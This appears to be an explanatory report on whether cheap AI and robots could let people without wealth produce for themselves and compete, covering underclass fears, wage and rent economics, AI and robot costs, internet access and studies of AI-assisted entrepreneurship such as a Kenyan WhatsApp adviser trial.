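# Could AI let people without wealth produce for themselves and compete, and what would stop them?

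## The question and the economics it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is lowering the price of work that used to require a trained person, such as drafting a contract, finding the fault in an engine or writing software. People with little money go without much of this work because they can't afford to buy it or to spend years learning to do it themselves. If AI makes expertise and production cheap, they might design and repair goods and provide services, for the market or for one another, and so escape material deprivation, which is the lack of enough food, housing, energy, health care or other basics. Whether they could depends on wages, ownership and trade, which economists debated long before computers existed.

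### The hope and the fear

The hopeful claim is that once expertise costs almost nothing and anyone may compete, the poor majority can provide for themselves. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) makes a version of this claim for developing countries. The Bank expects low-cost tools, which it calls "small AI", to bring scarce expertise to millions of people by text message, voice call and basic phone, even where electricity and internet access are limited. Its examples are faster medical screening, better weather forecasts for farmers and better lessons from teachers. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, called AI a "lifeline" for these economies (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*, 2026). The Bank's conditions, as listed in Roy's *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (2026), are electricity,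 internet, data systems, skills and strong institutions. Truthdig's *AI Has a Labor Problem* (2026) gives workers' experience of the gig economy, where people take jobs one at a time through an app, as a reason to distrust the Bank's optimism unless there is strong regulation.

The hopeful claim is that AI could help poor people as producers, as well as through services they receive, such as forecasts and diagnoses. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay on the global poor, describes how a poor country might use cheap AI tools to build industries that sell to its own people, with less need for imported expertise and expensive infrastructure. The essay's writer was not optimistic about this. A reader replied with a fuller mechanism, in which a community pools its money to pay for some AI and robotic help, which raises output, and the revenue buys more robots. Growth would then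 compound, even if it started slowly.

The fear is of a "permanent underclass". "Underclass" is used here as a neutral term for people who own little besides their ability to work. In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay for The New York Times, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) traced the American use of the term to the 1960s, when it described factory workers whom post-war automation had left behind. In the version now current in San Francisco, people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can replace human labour entirely. After that, owners of capital use machines that work better and more cheaply than people, and everyone else loses both their wages and any chance to move up from the class they are in. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned of a different version, in which an unemployed or very badly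 paid underclass would begin with people of "lower intellectual ability" and grow as AI overtook more of the population.

It is hard to tell how many people believe this. Sun told the professor Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, that the idea is in many ways a meme and a hyperbole, but that the vast majority of people she knew in the industry expected AI to increase inequality and reduce mobility by default. One of the most common replies she got from readers was that America already has an underclass. The newspaper Al Bayan, in *هل يسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي في ظهور "طبقة اجتماعية" جديدة؟* (2026), defined the term more usably as the combination of low pay, no productive assets, insecure work and blocked mobility. By that definition, most members of an underclass may well have jobs. Their position becomes permanent when the family can no longer pay for schooling, health and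 housing, so the children inherit it.

The part of the fear that concerns upward mobility depends on who owns capital, meaning machines, buildings, shares and other assets that yield an income. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) reports that about 3% of the US population is in the top tenth by wages, by capital income and by total income. In Mexico the figure is below 1%. The essay's Italian edition, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026), explains that having both kinds of income protects a family, because a salary makes up for a bad year on the stock market and savings make up for a lost job. About 60% of American households have negligible capital income and so lack the second protection. Fortune (2026) reported that the top 20% of US earners hold 87% of directly owned shares. Households without capital normally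 acquire it by saving from their wages, so a collapse in wages would also remove their usual way of acquiring it.

According to Sun, most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario. David Autor, an economist at MIT, argues that industries we cannot foresee will arise to meet new consumer demand as it emerges, just as earlier generations did not foresee flight attendants. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia thinks no human job is safe in the long run, once AI can outperform people at everything. Both could be right if they are describing different degrees of automation. Kantrowitz (2026), in *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass?*, answers "Maybe, But Likely Not" and calls predictions of such an underclass impossibly pessimistic about human nature.

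### Deprivation, inequality and two situations

Some of the disagreement also comes from confusing deprivation with inequality. A person who cannot heat a room is deprived regardless of what richer people have, whereas inequality is the gap between people. If the income of a country's poorest tenth doubles while that of its richest tenth grows tenfold, deprivation falls and inequality rises.

The economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that investment in AI data centres is crowding out house building and manufacturing. A data centre employs far fewer people than a factory for the same investment, so the shift lowers the demand for labour. This would happen even if AI never took over anyone's tasks. Krugman expects slower wage growth but probably no mass unemployment, which would mean more inequality. He also thinks real wages could conceivably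 fall, which would mean deprivation for people with nothing to spare.

The answer may also depend on how much of the work AI can do. With *AI as a tool*, AI does part of a job and a person still sells the result. For example, a mechanic asks a chatbot what a fault code means and then fixes the van. Under *full automation*, AI and robots can do all paid work at lower cost than people.

A poor seller with AI competes mostly against other people who also have it. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes growing evidence that workers with AI tools, training and complementary skills will pull away from workers without them. The price of the tools explains only part of that gap. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reports that the most advanced users have better tools and get them earlier. They have also spent hundreds of hours experimenting, and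 have to keep learning because the tools are updated so often.

Under full automation, skill would matter much less and ownership much more. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* says that concentrated ownership of an asset drives income inequality only if that asset generates a large share of all income. Wages are a large share of income today, which limits how much inequality ownership alone can cause. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to the owners of machines, land and other resources. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of getting richer. The Argument points out that almost every successful industrialisation began with textiles, which sold because labour was cheap, and that people don't buy goods like socks to feel connected to the person who made them.

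### Where AI stands in late 2026

At the end of 2026 AI is still a tool in most trades, but the share of whole jobs it can do alone is rising fast. The Remote Labor Index measures that share for freelance work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the index's 240 real projects, which come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's, and the agent passes if a paying client would accept its work as at least equally good, as the Center for AI Safety explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the index began, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Eight months later, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 16.1%, about double the next best model.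 Developers have released stronger models since.

Scores on shorter tasks are much higher. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% by 2025. They found steady improvement across many tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. The freelance projects average 25 hours or more, which gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If a project has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about one project in nine is free of errors. This also helps explain how the index could rise so quickly, since a small gain per step compounds over the whole job.

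The index leaves out physical work, and full automation would need robots as well as software. Sun suspects that people in the industry overestimate how easily other jobs will follow programming. AI can learn from a vast amount of public code, the context it needs is already on the computer, and anyone can check whether a program runs. Few of these things are true of the work of a plumber or a market trader.

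The job market also looks more like the tool situation than like full automation. Al Bayan reported that, up to early August 2026, the United States had seen no general jump in unemployment or layoffs clearly due to AI, and that output per worker had risen. But totals can hide a change that begins with firms not hiring, and Sun notes that employment is already declining among young workers in exposed occupations such as software engineering and customer service. Even Amodei has changed his emphasis. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 he discussed the automation of 90% of a job in terms of the Jevons paradox, the observation that total use of something may rise when it gets cheaper. A person whose job is 90% automated still has work to sell, but full automation would take over the last 10% too.

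### What sets a wage, a profit and a rent

The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. If three bakers make 300 loaves a day and a fourth brings the total to 360, the fourth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves. In a competitive market the wage tends towards the value of that extra output, because an employer who pays less loses staff to rivals and one who pays more loses money. AI can raise a worker's marginal product, as a good tool does. It can also cap the wage, because no employer will pay a baker more than it would cost to have a machine make the same 60 loaves. Employers who face little competition for workers can pay them less than the value of what they add. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blames sluggish wages on policy choices that gave employers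 too much power over typical workers, and thinks technology has had little to do with it.

*Constant returns to scale* means that doubling every input doubles output. If *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *F*(*K*, *L*) is their output, then output per worker is *F*(*K*, *L*)/*L* = *F*(*K*/*L*, 1). It depends on how much capital each worker has, not on the size of the economy. A village with the same tools and land per head as a nation would be just as productive per head. This is why some people think the poor could always fall back on a separate economy. But people without wealth have a low *K*/*L*, so they would produce less per worker.

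*Free entry* means that anyone can start selling. Suppose a phone repair costs $30 to provide, including a normal return for the repairer's time and tools, and sells for $50. The extra $20 attracts rivals, who undercut one another until the price falls to $30. A poor person can therefore enter the trade, but competition from other entrants keeps them from getting rich from it.

*Rent*, in economics, is income from owning something scarce that nobody can readily reproduce, such as well-placed land. Rivals who open more repair stalls still cannot create another corner beside the railway station. If AI makes a stall there more profitable, the landlord can charge more for the corner and so take part of what the repairer saves.

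### Loaves and repairs

A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would, even if it is worse at making everything. For example, a machine and a person might each be able to spend an hour either baking or repairing.

| | Loaves in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Loaves given up for one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
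| Person | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The machine is 100 times faster than the person at baking and 25 times faster at repairs. But it could bake two loaves in the time it takes to do one repair, while the person could bake only half a loaf in the time they need for one. The person and the machine's owner therefore both gain if a repair trades for anything between half a loaf and two loaves. Suppose it trades for 1.9 loaves. The person can do two repairs in an hour and earn 3.8 loaves, instead of the 1 loaf they could have baked. The machine could do those repairs in just under two and a half minutes, but it can bake 4 loaves in that time, so its owner can trade 3.8 loaves for the repairs and have 0.2 left over.

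The price of a repair stays near two loaves as long as customers want more repairs than people can supply, because machines must then do the rest at that cost. If people can meet the whole demand, they compete with one another and the price can fall towards half a loaf, where repairing pays no better than baking.

If the machine becomes ten times better at both tasks, its owner still gives up two loaves for each repair, and the person still earns almost 4 loaves an hour while the machine's output rises from 100 to 1,000. Inequality has soared, but the person is no poorer. If instead the machine gets better only at repairs and can do 150 an hour, its owner gives up two-thirds of a loaf for each one, so the person can earn at most about 1.3 loaves an hour. Trade still gets the person more bread than baking alone, as the principle implies. But if food, housing and heating cost the equivalent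 of 20 loaves a day, eight hours of repairs, which used to cover them with some to spare, now bring in fewer than 11.

Comparative advantage implies that people can gain from trade, but not that they will earn enough to live on. Hundreds of millions of people already work and trade but still go short of food. Even the fallback of one loaf an hour assumes the person can still get flour, fuel and an oven at the old price. If the owners of machines bid up the price of land and energy, wages could fall below subsistence.

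## What AI and cheap machines make cheaper, and what they leave expensive

AI lowers the price of a repair only to the extent that it can do the work involved. The price of any product or service has to cover up to five costs: *know-how* (deciding what to do), *labour time* (doing it), *materials and parts*, *equipment*, and *reaching the customer* (including travel, delivery and advertising). AI mainly lowers the cost of know-how, though it also saves labour time when the work happens on a computer. So far it has done little to lower the price of a drain pump or a litre of fuel. The table breaks down two invented bills of $120.

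| Part of the cost | Washing machine repair | A month's bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | $30 (diagnosis) | $40 |
| Labour time | $40 | $60 |
| Materials and parts | $35 | $0 |
| Equipment | included in labour | $5 |
| Reaching the customer | $15 (travel) | $15 |
| Total | $120 | $120 |

Free diagnosis cuts the $120 repair bill by 25%, to $90. A better AI can't increase that saving, because the diagnosis cost only $30. Free know-how cuts the bookkeeping bill by a third, to $80. If AI also does two-thirds of the sorting and data entry, the bill falls to $40.

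Once diagnosis is free, labour makes up 44% of the remaining repair bill and the part 39%. Any further saving has to come from faster work, cheaper parts or less travel. AI guidance may speed up the work, for example by sparing a novice an hour's search for a hidden screw. A customer who does the whole repair at home pays only for the $35 part, but gives up an afternoon and may have to buy tools. That could suit someone with more time than money, provided the repair works.

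### What AI costs to use

Most people pay for AI by monthly subscription or not at all. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Limits remain on file uploads, images and other tools (Help Net Security, *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users*, 2026). *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (Liu, 2026) lists the paid plans at $8 a month for Go, which may show ads, $20 for Plus, and $100 to $500 for Pro. Plus is the cheapest plan with OpenAI's best model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and Google charge about the same for their standard plans, and Google also has a $4.99 plan.

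Plus has cost $20 a month for three years, although the models have become much better. That is 50 cents a job for a repairer who does 40 jobs a month, but almost a week's income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

Software developers pay for AI models by the *token*, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Liu gives OpenAI's prices per million tokens as $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output with GPT-6 Luna, and $10 and $50 with Astra. A conversation about a broken washing machine that used 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output would cost a fifth of a cent with Luna and 20 cents with Astra. Even the Astra conversation would cost less than 1% of the $30 diagnosis, so someone who builds a repair assistant for a poor neighbourhood could offer it for free and still have a small bill.

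An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without a subscription or an internet connection. The main requirement is memory. Each parameter takes about half a byte when stored compactly, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 4 gigabytes and fits on many ordinary laptops. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the largest open-weight models, needs roughly 500 gigabytes, so it requires a server with several expensive chips.

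Running a model at home rarely saves a poor person money. A $500 laptop costs as much as 250,000 of the washing machine conversations at Luna's prices, and the small model that fits on it will usually give worse answers. Running a model at home makes more sense where the connection is bad, or where the user already owns the laptop or has private records to protect. Open-weight models also help people who never run them, because hosting companies can sell access to the same model and undercut one another.

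### Design

AI removes a larger share of the cost of software than of other kinds of design, because a program needs no materials and costs almost nothing to deliver. Suppose an AI agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 while building a small booking app for a hairdresser. At the prices Liu lists, that would cost $30 with Astra, $6 with the mid-range GPT-6.1 Sol and 30 cents with Luna, though a cheaper model may need more attempts. ChatGPT's free plan also includes limited use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

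A person still has to find out what the hairdresser wants, test the app, keep it running and fix it when a customer gets double-booked. Even the best agents failed most projects in the Remote Labor Index, so their work still needed a good deal of checking and finishing in 2026. Many other people can also now build the same app for $6.

Drawings for manufacture are harder than software. A drawing for a bracket gives its dimensions, material, finish and *tolerances*, which are how far each dimension may be off. AI can draft this from a description and explain why a hole needs to be slightly wider than the bolt, but somebody has to measure the machine the bracket will fit. A workshop makes what the drawing shows, so a hole half a millimetre too small can ruin a batch. A similar mistake in software takes a few minutes and a few more tokens to fix.

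3D printing avoids much of that risk, because a person can print one part, try it, and change the design. The most common kind of printer melts a plastic thread and lays it down in thin layers, following a digital model. Some design programs accept this model as a text description, such as a cylinder of a given width with a hole of a given depth, and AI can write that text. Someone who has never learned 3D design can describe a broken knob, give its measurements and get a file to print.

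A basic 3D printer costs a few hundred dollars, and plastic costs about $20 a kilogram. A knob that weighs 30 grams contains 60 cents' worth of plastic. If a $300 printer lasts 500 such parts, it adds another 60 cents to each one. The owner's time spent measuring, printing and sanding will usually be worth more than both combined.

In large numbers, plastic parts are much cheaper to mould in a factory than to print. If a mould costs $5,000 and each knob from it costs 20 cents, printing at $1.20 a knob is cheaper only for fewer than 5,000 knobs. A small maker therefore has the best chance with parts that few people need, such as a knob for a cooker that went out of production years ago or a handle shaped for one person's injured hand. Printed plastic also can't replace most of the parts that wear out in a machine. The $35 drain pump contains a motor, copper wire and rubber seals, and printed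 parts near a heating element would soften. Local workshops with laser cutters and computer-controlled mills can work in wood and metal, but they charge for machine time, which AI does not make cheaper.

### Repair

FixBot, the AI assistant of the repair company iFixit, helps people diagnose a fault, find the right part and follow a guide, by text, photo or voice. As of July 2026, iFixit's *FixBot Pro* gives free users 14 messages and 10 photos a day, with at most seven messages in any half hour. Paying users get 500 messages and 100 photos, and can upload manuals. Engadget's *iFixit’s new app uses AI to help you repair your stuff* reported a planned price of $4.99 a month or $50 a year. iFixit says it supports more than 72,000 products, and its free plan covers phones, laptops, home appliances and game consoles.

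Fourteen messages are probably enough for a person fixing their own phone. Someone who repairs phones for a living could use them up by the second or third job, but the paid plan would cost less than a sixth of a $30 diagnosis.

An AI assistant's repair advice depends on what the user can observe. If a washing machine will not drain, the assistant can suggest checking the filter, then the hose, then the pump, in order of how easy each is to reach. The user still has to open the machine, notice that the pump hums without turning, or measure whether electricity reaches it. An experienced repairer often identifies the fault by ear in a minute.

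Mistakes reduce the saving. If the AI's diagnosis leads to the wrong part in one more job out of every five than a repairer's does, the average job costs $7 more for parts and $3 more for second trips. That removes a third of the $30 saving, not counting the extra labour. Even a correct diagnosis is of little use where a manufacturer's software rejects the replacement part.

### Services

Bookkeeping, tutoring, legal forms and health questions require mostly know-how and time and few materials, so AI can in principle remove more of their cost than of a repair's. They differ in which costs remain and in how much harm a wrong answer can do.

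AI can sort a market trader's sales and expenses, explain which costs are tax-deductible and flag when a supplier has charged twice. But the trader still has to supply the figures. Paper receipts have to be photographed, which runs into the free plan's upload limits, or typed in, which takes time.

Free, unlimited text from AI comes close to replacing the most expensive part of tutoring, an adult who knows the subject and is available at any hour. Liu also reports that verified American schoolteachers can use a version of ChatGPT free until June 2027. A child still needs a device, a quiet place and a reason to keep going when the work gets dull. Human tutors provide much of that motivation.

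Legal forms are expensive for many people because they do not understand the questions. AI can explain a question about household income in plain words, turn a tenant's account of a leaking roof into a letter, and list the documents to attach. It does not lower the filing fee or remove the need to take a day off work for a hearing. Rules on professional advice may also limit what someone can sell based on the AI's answers.

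In health, too, AI can lower some costs but not others. OpenAI launched a health feature in ChatGPT on 23 July 2026, according to its list of announcements. An AI can help someone decide whether a rash needs a doctor, which might save a bus fare and a day's pay. If the rash does need a doctor, the examination, blood test and medicine cost what they did before.

The accuracy of free models has improved quickly. Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna, the free model, than with the model it replaced. The paid model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reduced them by 68%, so free users got most of the improvement. These figures are relative, so if 10 in 100 of the old model's answers had an error, about 4 in 100 of Luna's would. A family can lose its home because of a wrong deadline on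 an eviction notice, and the people who rely most on free answers are also the least able to pay someone to check them.

### Who goes without

About 6 billion people were using the internet in 2025 and 2.2 billion were not, according to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2025). Developing Telecoms puts the share of people online at 94% in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. A free chatbot can't help the other 77% in low-income countries unless someone else uses it for them or it works by voice call or plain text message, as the World Bank hopes "small AI" will.

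Connections also differ in quality. CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion* reports that 5G reaches 4% of people in low-income countries and 84% in high-income ones, where people use nearly eight times as much mobile data. Text is the only form of AI that a poor connection hardly affects, because a 300-word answer takes about two kilobytes. A clear photo of a circuit board can easily take a thousand times as much, so a slow connection hinders diagnosing a machine from photos more than drafting a letter.

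ITU also reports that, within countries, mobile broadband takes a much larger share of income from the poorest 40% than from people on an average income. The same is true of AI subscriptions, though OpenAI adjusts the price of Go in some local markets, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. Free users get the newer GPT-6 Luna and the agent for longer tasks only in the desktop app, Liu reports, so the free plan is less useful to people who have only a phone.

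AI models tend to make more mistakes in many African and Asian languages because they learn largely from text on the web, where English is abundant and those languages barely appear. They also tend to split a sentence in those languages into more tokens than the same sentence in English. If a sentence in Amharic takes three times as many tokens as its English translation, a developer pays three times as much to process it, and a user reaches a token-based limit three times as fast. People who cannot read would most naturally use voice, but ChatGPT's free plan limits how much they can use it.

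### Which trades use it

American businesses have adopted AI fastest in work that consists of handling information. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms in its regular business survey used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), based on a special round of the same survey, puts the share at 18%. Those firms account for 32% of employment because larger firms are more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it.

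The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* breaks down the national results by industry and shows agriculture, transport and construction lagging behind in AI use. The reason may be that AI can do less of their work. A plumbing firm can use it for quotes, invoices and advertisements, but fitting a boiler takes as long as before, whereas an accounting firm can use AI for most of what it sells.

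It is hard to tell from this survey how fast AI use is growing, because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It now asks whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", where it previously asked about producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). A builder who drafts emails with a chatbot counts under the new question but might not have under the old one. The survey also covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out a woman who repairs phones alone at a market stall, although she is closer than a bank to the people this report is about.

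### What affordable robots can do

Making labour time cheaper in physical work would require robots, and their prices have fallen substantially. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Nori A3, and *This $3,555 Humanoid Robot Is Slow, Basic, Cheap. Mission Accomplished* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the Flourish 1. The other prices in the table come from *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026).

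| Robot | Price | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nori A3 | $1,688 | Owner has to teach it tasks; second batch of 100 |
| Flourish 1 | $3,555 | Slow, basic home robot |
| Unitree R1 Air | from $4,900 | On sale online |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | On sale online |
| 1X Neo | $20,000, or $499 a month | Pre-orders; no confirmed delivery to a customer |
| Agility Digit | about $200,000 | Moves plastic boxes in warehouses |

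The robots that reliably earn money are among the more expensive ones. Digit's maker told Modern Robotics & A.I. that the robot has moved more than 100,000 boxes at one warehouse with about 98% accuracy. Makers shipped about 16,500 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, mostly to factories, laboratories and schools.

Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) reviews, task by task, what robots can do without human control. In warehouses, robots pick up thousands of kinds of object with over 99% reliability, because the owner can arrange the building around them. Homes are harder, since every kitchen is different and people keep moving things. Folding laundry and tidying are the household tasks closest to commercial use, and robots have done both in homes that were new to them. Cooking is much further off. The main difficulty is doing a task with new objects in a new place without retraining,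 which engineers call *transfer*.

Repair demands a lot of transfer, because each job involves a different machine with a different fault. Epoch AI found that no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and it is hard to see, and that robots had managed only parts of assembling flat-pack furniture. Cheap robots therefore can't yet reduce the $40 for labour in the repair bill, which the repairer still earns and the customer still has to pay.

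Cleaning might be the first work in which poor workers compete with robots. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that Tau Robotics has started renting out cleaning robots in San Francisco for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. It also reports that each robot costs $50,000 to make. Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* reports that the robots vacuum well and can do basic counter wiping, but have difficulty with clutter and picking things up from the floor. Human operators help remotely.

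AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026) reports that 149 yuan ($22) buys three hours of cleaning by a person and a robot in Beijing. The robot sweeps, tidies and wipes surfaces, while the person deals with the client and does the deep disinfection, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen*. Lin Meiqiong, a 56-year-old cleaner, told AFP that the robot had reduced her workload "a bit". The price may not cover the cost, since companies run such services largely to gather data.

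Robots will probably replace higher-paid cleaners before lower-paid ones, and a rough calculation shows why. Neo runs for four hours on a charge, according to Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. At $499 a month and one charge a day, each hour of use costs about $4.20. Epoch AI estimates that household robots are two to ten times slower than people. If Neo is five times slower, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $21, or about $7 with three charges a day. That could be attractive in San Francisco, at least for the chores Neo can manage. In a city where cleaners earn $1 an hour, Neo would have to become at least seven times cheaper or faster to save anyone money, even with three charges a day.

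## What trials and business registers show about poor and first-time sellers using AI

Lower costs from AI don't necessarily raise a person's income. The person also has to start selling, stay in business, and have money left after paying for parts, rent and mobile data. It helps to consider these three outcomes separately, because a rise in new businesses doesn't necessarily mean that incomes are rising.

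*Entry* means starting a business, for example by registering a firm or putting a first product on sale. *Survival* means still trading after a set time, such as a year. *Income* is what the owner takes home, which for a small business is roughly its profit. Suppose 100 people use AI to open online shops, and 40 of the shops are still open a year later. Entry is 100 and survival is 40%, but there may be only 10 owners who earn more than they did before.

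Whether a business survives does not always show how well its owner is doing. An owner may close a shop to take a better job, while a woman who earns $2 a day selling fruit may carry on for ten years because nobody will hire her.

### Who starts a business

The largest study of business entry comes from China. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) used records of more than 12 million firms that registered between 2021 and 2024, and mapped them into hexagons of about 5 square kilometres. They took AI patent filings between 2010 and 2019 as a sign of local AI skills. They then compared hexagons where at least one organisation had filed for such a patent with others in the same city, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but the release drew attention to what such models could do, and Chinese companies soon launched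 their own.

Suppose the number of new firms per quarter rises from 20 to 27 in a hexagon with AI patents, and from 10 to 12 in one without. Subtracting the second increase, 2, from the first, 7, removes the effect of anything that affected the whole city, such as a tax change, and leaves 5 as the estimated effect of AI. The study's actual estimate is also about 5 extra firms per hexagon per quarter, or around 51,000 a quarter across the country, which is 6.0% of all new firms after the release.

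China also dropped its strict Covid restrictions in December 2022, a month after the release, and districts full of offices and universities might have recovered faster than others anyway. But such districts usually have many non-AI patents too, and Cai and colleagues found no comparable rise around those unrelated to AI. The two kinds of hexagon had also followed similar trends before the release. The 6.0% is still uncertain, because the method measures only the difference between hexagons. The true figure is higher if AI also helped people start firms where there were no AI patents, and lower if some founders merely registered in a technology district instead of a few streets away.

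All of the increase came from firms with registered capital below 1 million yuan (roughly $150,000), while registrations of larger firms fell. The new firms had less capital, fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams. A smaller share of founders had started another firm in the previous three years, which suggests more were beginners. Entry rose most in retail, business services and online services, where AI can do more of the work, and fell slightly in construction and manufacturing.

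A small firm's founder is not necessarily poor, however. A consultancy whose founder put in $100,000 counts as small in these data. The extra firms also appeared in only about one hexagon in sixteen, where people already had AI skills. The study cannot show what AI did for a poor district with no AI engineers, because such districts are its baseline.

AI may also remove some of the jobs from which people start businesses. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that American startups whose tasks AI could do most easily cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior roles. The people who lost those jobs spent longer unemployed and moved to lower-paid work. Investors meanwhile spread their money over more and smaller investments, which helped new firms form and roughly made up for the lost jobs. A junior employee without savings or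 contacts among investors could easily lose their job without benefiting from the new investment.

### Whether new ventures last

A registration does not show whether a firm ever sold anything. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, looked at what happened after entry, though only for digital products. They used data on 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and users vote for what they like. Launches rose by 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and had nearly doubled from the 2022 level by 2025. By then, launches by one person had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. The share of solo founders rose most in fields where teams had been usual, such as financial technology, so AI was probably doing some of the work of a partner.

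Before ChatGPT, 95.1% of solo launches on Product Hunt had no update on the site within a year. Afterwards, 97% had none. The authors conclude that much of the new entry was short-lived experimentation. They are probably right, but most solo launches were short-lived before ChatGPT too. At those rates, if solo launches doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number with an update would still rise from 49 to 60. A missing update is also weak evidence that a venture has closed, since a founder can improve an app without announcing it on the site.

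Short-lived experiments are less of a problem when they are cheap. A poor person can afford to abandon an app that took $6 in tokens and a few weekends to build, but not a shop with a year's lease.

Teams' share of the top ten in the site's daily rankings rose from 50% to 53%, even as their share of all launches fell by two percentage points. Most of that gain went to teams of more than three people. The rankings depend on votes and comments in the first day, so larger teams may do better because they know more people who will vote for them. Kim and colleagues think the advantage comes from combining different people's knowledge and experience, and they warn against generalising from one software website. They had no data on revenue, so the apps that ranked highest may not be the ones that made money.

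### Business advice by WhatsApp in Kenya

The most informative study on income is an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, which ran from May to November 2023. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, built a business adviser on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and offered it through WhatsApp. They gave the model information about the kind of business it would be advising so that it would suggest, for example, an informal savings group rather than venture capital. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and the owner could type a number for more detail on any of them.

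The researchers surveyed every owner three times, then gave 322 of them, chosen at random, free and unlimited access to the adviser. The other 318 got a standard guide to running a small business. Four more surveys over about two months asked both groups about revenue and profit. Because the researchers assigned the adviser at random, later differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect talent or location. The guide served as a placebo, since owners who receive any help may think harder about their business or give the researchers rosier answers. Only one owner mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business.

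The businesses included farms, food stalls, clothes shops and internet cafés. Average profit was 19,550 shillings (about $120) a month, but 5% of owners made less than about $15 and 5% made more than $340. The owners were not typical of poor Kenyans. They had answered a Facebook advertisement, their median age was 26, and 53% had completed college, according to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues. More than a third already used ChatGPT at least once a week.

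On average, access to the adviser had no detectable effect. But the effect differed between owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median before the experiment and those whose businesses had been doing worse, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. The percentages below come from the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, and the last column comes from its appendix.

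| Owners | Estimated effect on revenue and profit | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|---|
| All | Not detectable | 32 times in 100 |
| Worse than the median before | Nearly 10% lower | Less than once in 100 |
| Better than the median before | Over 15% higher | 7 times in 100 |

The evidence that the adviser harmed struggling businesses is stronger than the evidence that it helped successful ones. The researchers' corrections for multiple comparisons weaken both results slightly, but the evidence of harm remains stronger.

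Profits varied so much from owner to owner that an experiment of this size could easily have missed an average gain of a few per cent. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues' best estimate of the average effect was 3% to 4%, about a third of what in-person training achieves. The adviser cost a few dollars per person, whereas most training programmes cost hundreds. At that price, a 3% rise in average profits could still be good value, though not for the owners who lost 10%.

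### Why the same adviser helped some and hurt others

Struggling owners used the adviser about as much as successful ones and asked about similar things. They also received similar suggestions, around two dozen per owner on average. The researchers trained a program to guess from an owner's messages whether the owner was in the struggling or the successful half, and it did no better than chance.

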